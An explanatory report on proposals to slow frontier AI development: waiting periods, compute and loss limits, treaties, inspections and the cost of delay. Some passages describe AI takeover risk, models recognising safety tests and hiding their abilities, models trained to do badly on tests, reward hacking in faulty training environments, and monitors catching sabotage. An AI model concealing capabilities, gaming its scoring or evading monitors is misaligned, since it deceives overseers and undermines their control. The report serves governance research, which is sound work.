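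Whether a year or two is a lot depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose developers have two years before models become critically dangerous, and a slowdown gives them two more. If alignment will take one to four years, and is as likely to take one to two as two to four, the extra time raises the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 100%. If it could take anywhere from one year to 32, with each doubling in that range (one to two years, two to four, and so on) equally likely, the chance rises only from 20% to 40%. Amodei must therefore believe that the problem is close to being solved. Lifland, who expects it to take many years, has reason to think that two more would help much less.

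Lifland and colleagues give an example using numbers they stress are highly uncertain. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating coding to outclassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive work in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the United States instead uses its lead over China to proceed more carefully, the risk falls to about 40%. In this example, Amodei is right that a modest delay makes a great difference, but the remaining risk is enormous. With three frontier companies, that risk equals roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

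### When should it start?

Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the milestone they call Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They think time becomes more valuable after it, because moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and government.

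A uniform slowdown would add most of the extra time too early. In the growth model's worked example, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. Halving the pace throughout would add 4.5 months to the first doubling but only two weeks to the ninth, when the systems are most powerful. A limit of one doubling every 4.5 months would instead add nothing to the first and four months to the ninth.

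Waiting for the ideal moment to slow down is risky, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Starting early would set a precedent and teach regulators how to pace AI while mistakes would do less harm. It could also give companies time to secure their models, so that China did not steal the most dangerous ones as soon as American companies built them.

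Lifland's co-authors disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately, but all of them want a moderate trial now. People can work on laws, vaccine factories and retraining programmes without waiting for more capable AI, which strengthens the case for starting early.

### Who would have to take part?

If a slowdown leaves out a developer that can reach the frontier, that developer eventually sets the pace. Amodei's three-step plan would extend coverage gradually, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order:

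1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has begun doing this.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
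3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them. Amodei would keep restrictions on chip exports to China in the meantime.

The first step does not slow anyone down, but it makes promises to slow down easier to believe. The second can gain only as much time as the democracies' lead allows. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped entirely, China would catch up in about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from the third step.

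In November, Amodei outlined a US law that would put much of the second step into effect. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers could block a model's release or further training. The power over internal work is essential because an intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a company, using models the public had never seen.

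The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, thinks an agreement must cover far more than the leading companies. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), member countries would agree not to develop superintelligence by any means, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from developing it. Only members would be allowed to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

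These obligations go further than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was designed to contain a weapon that already exists. The institute's drafters argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right, a treaty that left out one capable country would fail. But that country might regard measures to stop it as an attack, so trying to cover every capable country could itself cause conflict.

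### Why isn't a limit on hardware enough?

Early proposals focused on computing power. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft ban on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, but a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable AI as software improves. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, then after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what would have needed 256 times as much computing power at the start. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to halve the cap every 4.5 months, or every two weeks if research were ten times as fast as it is today.

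Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would target hardware instead, halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. This would slow the feedback loops that run through chip design and production, but it would do much less to slow software research on existing chips, where an explosion would probably begin. The moratorium would be more effective if a shortage of chips for experiments turned out to be the main bottleneck.

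Lifland and colleagues propose several ways to restrain software research directly. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers. They could not train new frontier models, though they might stockpile data for later. Human engineers would keep making existing models more efficient.

A less drastic rule would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. To stop companies from disguising capabilities research as safety research, the rule would require them to publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that cheated would pay the full cost of the research but share the benefits with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues still assume that the safety work would produce some ideas useful for capabilities, equivalent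 to spending another 5% of computing power on capabilities research.

Other proposals limit which models may do AI research. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying this idea with its own 14-day wait, during which its safety and security staff may use the new model. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of about nine months.

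The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of models hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people lose control after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months.

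In practice, older models would continue the research during each wait. The table applies such waits to the growth model's worked example, with a new model arriving every three months.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Time for software to improve 512-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 25 months |
| 14 days | 26 months |
| 90 days | 37 months |
| 9 months | 56 months |

The example leaves out growth in chips and human staff, which makes the nine-month wait look stricter than it would be. This omission is why the last figure in the table exceeds the 40 months that the same improvement would take at today's pace. The table also depends on the example's assumption that automated research accelerates.

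A waiting period has much less effect if AI progress doesn't accelerate. A model that finished training nine months ago is nine months behind at today's pace, but at ten times that pace it would be behind by what now takes seven and a half years. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion could accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

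### What should decide when it ends?

A fixed-length pause could end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes an alternative in which developers halt certain kinds of work until they have strong confidence that it is safe. Because some systems may be inherently unsafe, developers would be agreeing to a pause that could be permanent.

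In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated pausing scheme in which, if a model failed a safety test, work on it and on similar models would stop. This early design included a condition for ending the pause, with developers resuming once they had put adequate safeguards in place. Developers would have to stop only when there was evidence of danger. But the scheme would fail if the tests missed the danger, or if a model learned to recognise the tests and hide what it could do.

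Amodei's outline for a US law has a similar condition that would apply continuously. At certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a stronger model unless it had made matching gains in safety and security. Progress would speed up or slow down with the safety work, so nobody would have to choose the length of the slowdown in advance.

Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit risk rather than speed. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming months, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could go faster if it made a strong case that its next step was safe. It would also have reason to withdraw a misaligned model, which a limit on speed alone does not require. However, the estimates would depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower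 numbers, and bias would be hard to prove.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse a poorly designed mechanism by slowing down every company except one it favours. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse this way because the same percentages apply to every company and violations are easier to prove.

However an agreement ends, it must deal with any chips that companies bought in the meantime but could not use for frontier research, an accumulation known as an overhang. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use all those chips at once and cause a faster explosion than the one they had postponed. To discourage this, *AI 2040* includes what Lifland and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction". In a planned exit, governments could instead raise the permitted pace gradually. If they doubled it every year, going from today's pace to ten times that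 would take more than three years, and they could stop at any point if something went wrong.

### Slow down or stop?

The bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of several leading AI companies support the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", and says the United States would work toward a worldwide ban.

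The table compares these designs. Chan and colleagues list tools that several designs could use, such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period and the power to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They do not recommend any particular design.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who it covers | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a danger test | Developers of similar models | As long as safeguards are inadequate | Developers add safeguards and resume |
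| Waiting period (Amodei) | A company trains a significantly more capable model | US companies at or near the frontier | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer | The wait expires |
| Safety thresholds (Amodei) | Capabilities outrun safety and security | US companies at or near the frontier | As long as safety lags | Safety catches up |
| US pacing (Lifland and colleagues) | AI automates coding, with trials earlier | US frontier companies | About a year if China does not join | An international deal, or a return to speed to stay ahead of China |
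| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US and China agree to act | The US and China, then other countries | Delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Developers build superintelligence |
| Draft treaty | Countries join | Members, with measures against non-members | Open-ended | Members decide superintelligence is no longer premature |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Congress passes the bill | Advanced AI development in the US | Until the new department has rules | The department approves individual systems |
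| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress passes the bill | Superintelligence in the US | Permanent | It doesn't |

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He writes that Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can see the edge. But slowing down gives developers more time to react, which helps if they can recognise the danger soon enough to stop. Pacing therefore depends on tests that reveal dangerous abilities before a model can use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an agreement strong enough to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, which would leave a wide margin for error.

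A ban also needs a test for which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI. A court might find that models already on sale in 2026 meet the definition, given what they can do in mathematics and programming. A narrower definition would avoid that result but would let companies get much closer to superintelligence before the ban applied.

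## How could the pace be measured and a limit enforced?

Whichever design they choose, governments and companies need a measure of AI progress that is hard to manipulate, and inspectors who can find a violation before the violator gets far ahead. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's data and three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

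### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. To test the model, researchers show it text it has never seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −ln p, and the loss is the average penalty over all n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

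A model that gave the correct token a 90% probability gets a penalty of 0.11. At 50% the penalty is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. Researchers often instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that this number tracks the source of most of AI's abilities. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only the parts it would have guessed wrong. In this view, a model gains intelligence by learning to compress, and developers' other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence.

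OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models give to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

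Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". The companies would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. For example, monitors might have to catch 99% of the sabotage attempts in a standard test.

Loss has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. A mathematics test stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, but models can usually still get a little better at predicting text. Researchers can also forecast loss from smaller training runs, so a company could know before starting an expensive run whether the model would cross the limit. And unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on loss also covers improvements that come from better software.

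### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, and the pretraining loss measures none of this. Kaplan illustrates this by comparing loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives some of the figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
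|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by only about 0.002, roughly a month of progress at the pace before 2026, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

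Regulators who tracked only loss would also have missed an earlier acceleration. OpenAI's loss figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of a 90% acceleration in Epoch's public capability index to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

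Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want their models to look weak. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

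In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because the penalty for a token with zero probability is infinite. A smaller distortion would be harder to notice. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, each of those tokens would carry a penalty of about 21, raising the average loss by about 0.02. That would hide almost a year of progress at the old pace, or about seven weeks at the pace of 2026.

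Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant cases, but think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. For instance, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which could change the loss for reasons unrelated to the limit.

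Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in simulated environments that score its work. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to exploit the fault instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

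Pachocki had already acknowledged four difficulties with loss as a measure. It misses advances outside pretraining, it doesn't correspond to any specific danger, and nobody knows how low it can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. It is also hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average penalty of 0.9, for a total of 900. A model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 900 tokens has an average penalty of 1.0, so it looks weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different test texts, so outsiders can compare how fast their losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set.

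Larsen and colleagues are more worried about overhang. Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. A thief could steal the methods, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Reinforcement learning alone may also be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would therefore restrict pretraining research as well. They still think a simple ban on lower losses for the next few months would help, if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

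Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These could support the waiting period that Amodei wants for new models. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest.

### Other measures of pace

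Capability indices measure the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical method similar to those that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In a standard version of such a method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all these values together from a large table of results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

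An index of this kind includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. By then a company could already be using the model for research, or someone could have stolen it. A company could also train the model to do badly on the tests. Comparing companies requires shared tests here too. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

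The share of research that AI leads could give an earlier warning. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's method for measuring this share, reports that in August 2026 Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. An AI model grades how much of each task Claude did, so outsiders would need a common method and a way to check the grader, perhaps with another company's model. The share would work better as a warning than as a limit, because a company could keep it low by having a person approve each step without really making the decision.

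Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort, so the reports could help them judge whether an explosion is likely as well as whether one has begun.

Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In one week of July 2026, the company used 6% of its AI research computing for safety, according to Park. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that allots 25% of all computing power to safety and 5% to capabilities, which would require that share to be about 83%. Auditors could check such figures by reclassifying a random sample of jobs, but first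 everyone would have to agree on what counts as safety research.

A cap on the computing power of each training run would be simpler, but the obvious threshold, 10^26 operations, may be too high. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than that to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer operations. Some of these models may still meet the legal definition, because McCandlish may not have counted everything the law does, such as later rounds of training.

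In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that rules built around the scale of pretraining would suit AI less well as developers turned to methods such as reasoning at length. Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI, so a rule that covered only the newer methods would have failed too. A limit on total computing power would cover both. It may be especially useful for limiting reinforcement learning, because a model learns from far less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining, by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

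No single measure covers everything, as the table shows.

| Measure | When inspectors could know it | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Before training, from a forecast | Reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | After training | Abilities that a company or model hides |
| Share of research AI leads | During research | How much faster the research goes |
| Computing power | Before and during training | Better software |

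### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could check the numbers that companies report. Anthropic intends to bring them in from several organisations and have them monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

Chan and colleagues point to two American regulators as models for placing inspectors inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants to watch daily operations, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners inside the largest banks. These inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can change the terms or ask them to leave.

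Even a legal right of access isn't always enough. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex bets on companies' debts, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A US Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left data about those bets out of its routine reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. An AI company could give evaluators access to its offices and computers without telling them about its most important project. Evaluators would need a complete list of the company's chips and research jobs so they could choose what to examine.

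Auditors could look for forbidden projects by inspecting a random sample of a company's research jobs. If a forbidden project accounts for 1% of the jobs, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one forbidden job. If it accounts for only 0.1%, auditors need to inspect about 3,000 jobs for the same chance. These figures assume that the company's list of jobs is complete and that auditors recognise a forbidden job when they see one. Companies would also have to keep records that auditors could search, since about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone.

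METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how difficult it is to publish what evaluators find. Although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. This helps keep the public from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one. But a rival company deciding whether to keep slowing down would want the evidence itself, or at least a verdict from evaluators it had helped choose.

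Open Philanthropy warns that outside evaluators already have too little access, and that stricter security will make access harder to get. An evaluator who knew the secrets of several frontier companies would also be a valuable target for spies. As a precaution, evaluators could work only on the company's own machines and take out nothing except their conclusions.

### Reporting laws

Some companies already have to report to governments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

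These laws deal mainly with safety practices and accidents, and a company could double its pace of research without having an accident. Chan and colleagues find that the existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company should measure. California requires developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but it doesn't require them to report how much research AI does or how fast their software is improving.

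Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could narrow this gap by requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, not only before it sells one. They think the strictest rules should apply to companies whose models are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of research ability.

The penalties are also small compared with what a company could gain by racing. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that size may get a company to file a report on time, but enforcing a limit on pace would require much larger penalties.

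### Inspecting chips and data centres

An agreement between countries cannot rely on company reports, because a government might help its own companies cheat. Inspectors would need evidence they could collect or verify themselves. Chips are a good place to start because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one layer failed, another might still reveal a violation. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. The table compares these approaches with more familiar methods, such as satellite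 images and site visits.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Large purchases of new chips | Smuggled chips, or chips bought before the agreement |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Site visits | The number and type of chips | Secret sites, and changes between visits |
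| Chip features and attached devices | Large training runs, or chips that have moved | Unmonitored chips, tampering, and the purpose of a job |
| Audits of code and records | Forbidden research | Work on other computers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that employees know about | Projects with very few employees |

Frontier training runs are not always large enough to be obvious. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about 13,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 26 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, but a government could hide the chips among existing factories or ordinary data centres. A cluster of several hundred thousand chips would be much harder to hide.

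Monitoring devices could probably detect pretraining, because it requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. To a device that measures only electricity use and network traffic, this can look much like answering customers' questions. Automated researchers would look similar, since they too are models generating text. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might have to examine some of the text or code, which raises privacy and security problems.

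In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider several possible agreements under conservative assumptions about technology and politics, and conclude that some could be verified. A limit on very large training runs is probably easier to verify than a limit on research, because inspectors can check training runs mostly by accounting for chips.

### Why research ideas are harder to monitor

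Inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips, because a new training method may fit in a few lines of code and a researcher can carry it to another company in their head. They can monitor experiments, since ideas usually need testing, but a small test may use too little computing power to attract attention. A test that occupies 1,000 chips for a day uses 0.1% of that day's capacity at a company with a million chips.

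Much research also has more than one use. A method that halves the cost of training a safety monitor may do the same for a more capable model, and an inspector could not tell from the code alone why the company had developed it. To confirm that a company was not improving its methods, the inspector would also have to read the newest ones, which rivals would most like to steal.

A ban on research can fail badly without inspections, as the ban on biological weapons did. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian work. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Like AI research, biology can look the same whether its purpose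 is permitted or forbidden, so a laboratory's location and size are not enough to show what it is for.

An automated AI project might need only a few dozen people, so there would be far fewer potential defectors. But AI researchers run on computers that can record all their work, while people can develop an idea without writing anything down. If inspectors had complete, reliable records, they could use AI to search them for forbidden research. This could make automated research easier to monitor than human research, but only on chips that the inspectors knew about, and only if the AI researchers' written reasoning reflected what they were doing.

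### How fast would inspectors have to be?

A violator that moves at ten times today's pace makes 30 months of progress in three months. If the violation goes undetected for that long, the violator ends up 27 months ahead of a rival that started level and stayed at today's pace. In general, a violator that moves at m times today's pace gains m − p months of lead each month, where p is the permitted pace as a multiple of today's. Inspectors and governments must find, confirm and stop the violation within H/(m − p) months to keep the lead below H months.

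The table assumes that everyone else stays at today's pace.

| Violator's pace | Lead after three months | Time available to keep the lead below six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 times today's | 27 months | 20 days |
| 30 times today's | 87 months | 6 days |

Governments would need time to respond to a violation even after inspectors visited. Suppose inspectors visit once a month, take two weeks to analyse what they find, and then need a month to persuade the other governments to act. A violation that began just after a visit could last 74 days. At the tenfold pace, that is enough for a lead of about 22 months. The reporting deadlines in current laws are also long at that pace. Five months of progress would occur within California's 15-day deadline, and one month of progress within New York's 72-hour deadline.

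The table overstates how much a small secret project could gain, because such a project would have fewer chips for both experiments and AI researchers. If research speed fell in proportion to the number of chips, a project with a tenth of a company's chips would run at a tenth of full speed. Full speed is ten times today's pace, so the project would only match today's pace and gain no lead. But if a tenfold cut in chips slowed research only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, the project would move at about 3.2 times today's pace and gain a lead of six and a half months in three months. The number of chips inspectors can safely miss therefore depends on how much having fewer chips slows research.

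The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its target deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material on how quickly a state could turn it into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. AI inspectors could also set deadlines according to how much a violator could gain before being caught. They would have to shorten those deadlines as automated research got faster, eventually replacing periodic visits with continuous monitoring.

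Continuous monitoring would produce many false alarms. If an automated system checked 200 data centres every day and wrongly reported a violation in one check out of 1,000, it would raise 73 false alarms a year. Governments could not impose sanctions each time, but they could pause the suspicious job while people investigated. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work out procedures for such pauses in advance with data centre operators and AI companies. A mistaken pause might delay a company by a few days, so governments could allow pauses on weak evidence and save heavier penalties for confirmed violations.

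## Could slowing down do more harm than good?

A mistaken pause of a few days does little harm, but a slowdown lasting years could do a lot. It would postpone cures and economic growth and give somebody the power to hold back a major technology. The fifth premise therefore depends on how these harms compare with the danger a slowdown removes.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity isn't safe if it stops developing AI. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, which superintelligent AI might learn to cure. People who want to stop AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may get a better surgeon by waiting, but may also die before then.

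Amodei also cites AI's benefits as a reason not to stop. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose AI would eventually prevent nearly all such deaths, and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay would then lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe, so it would save lives on balance only if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.75 points. This is true even if the cures would arrive gradually, because the delay would postpone each of them by a year.

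In the example by Lifland and colleagues, roughly a year of American caution cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. If a takeover would kill everyone, that 35-point fall is nearly 50 times the break-even figure. But someone who puts the danger at 2%, and thinks a year of research would remove a tenth of it, expects a fall of only 0.2 points. That is below break-even, so they should oppose the delay. The two sides can disagree about the delay even if they agree about how many lives AI could save.

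Smaller measures don't have to reduce risk as much to be worthwhile. Lifland projects that Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period for new models would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If medical progress were also delayed by four months, about 20 million more people would die, and the waiting period would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points to offset those deaths.

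Slowing down would also reduce wealth. If AI would raise economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 6% lower in every later year. That is a large loss, but a catastrophe would take everything. Bostrom cites the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argue that as people get richer, extra income matters less to them while extra years of life stay valuable. A society expecting great wealth therefore has more reason to be careful.

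This objection applies to any slowdown that works, but how much harm it does depends on its design. A limit on frontier training doesn't stop hospitals and drug companies from using existing models, so it should delay medical progress less than it delays AI progress.

### How long should people wait?

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

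A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe at launch today, and let q be the rate at which research lowers it, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−qt). People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Their life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after:

t* = (1/q) × ln[p₀(m₀ + q)/(m₀ − m₁)]

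If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is the best choice. The table gives the best waiting time for several starting points.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
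| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the danger quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research barely reduces it, people die during the wait for little benefit.

The model overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. A more realistic rate would justify longer waits than those in the table.

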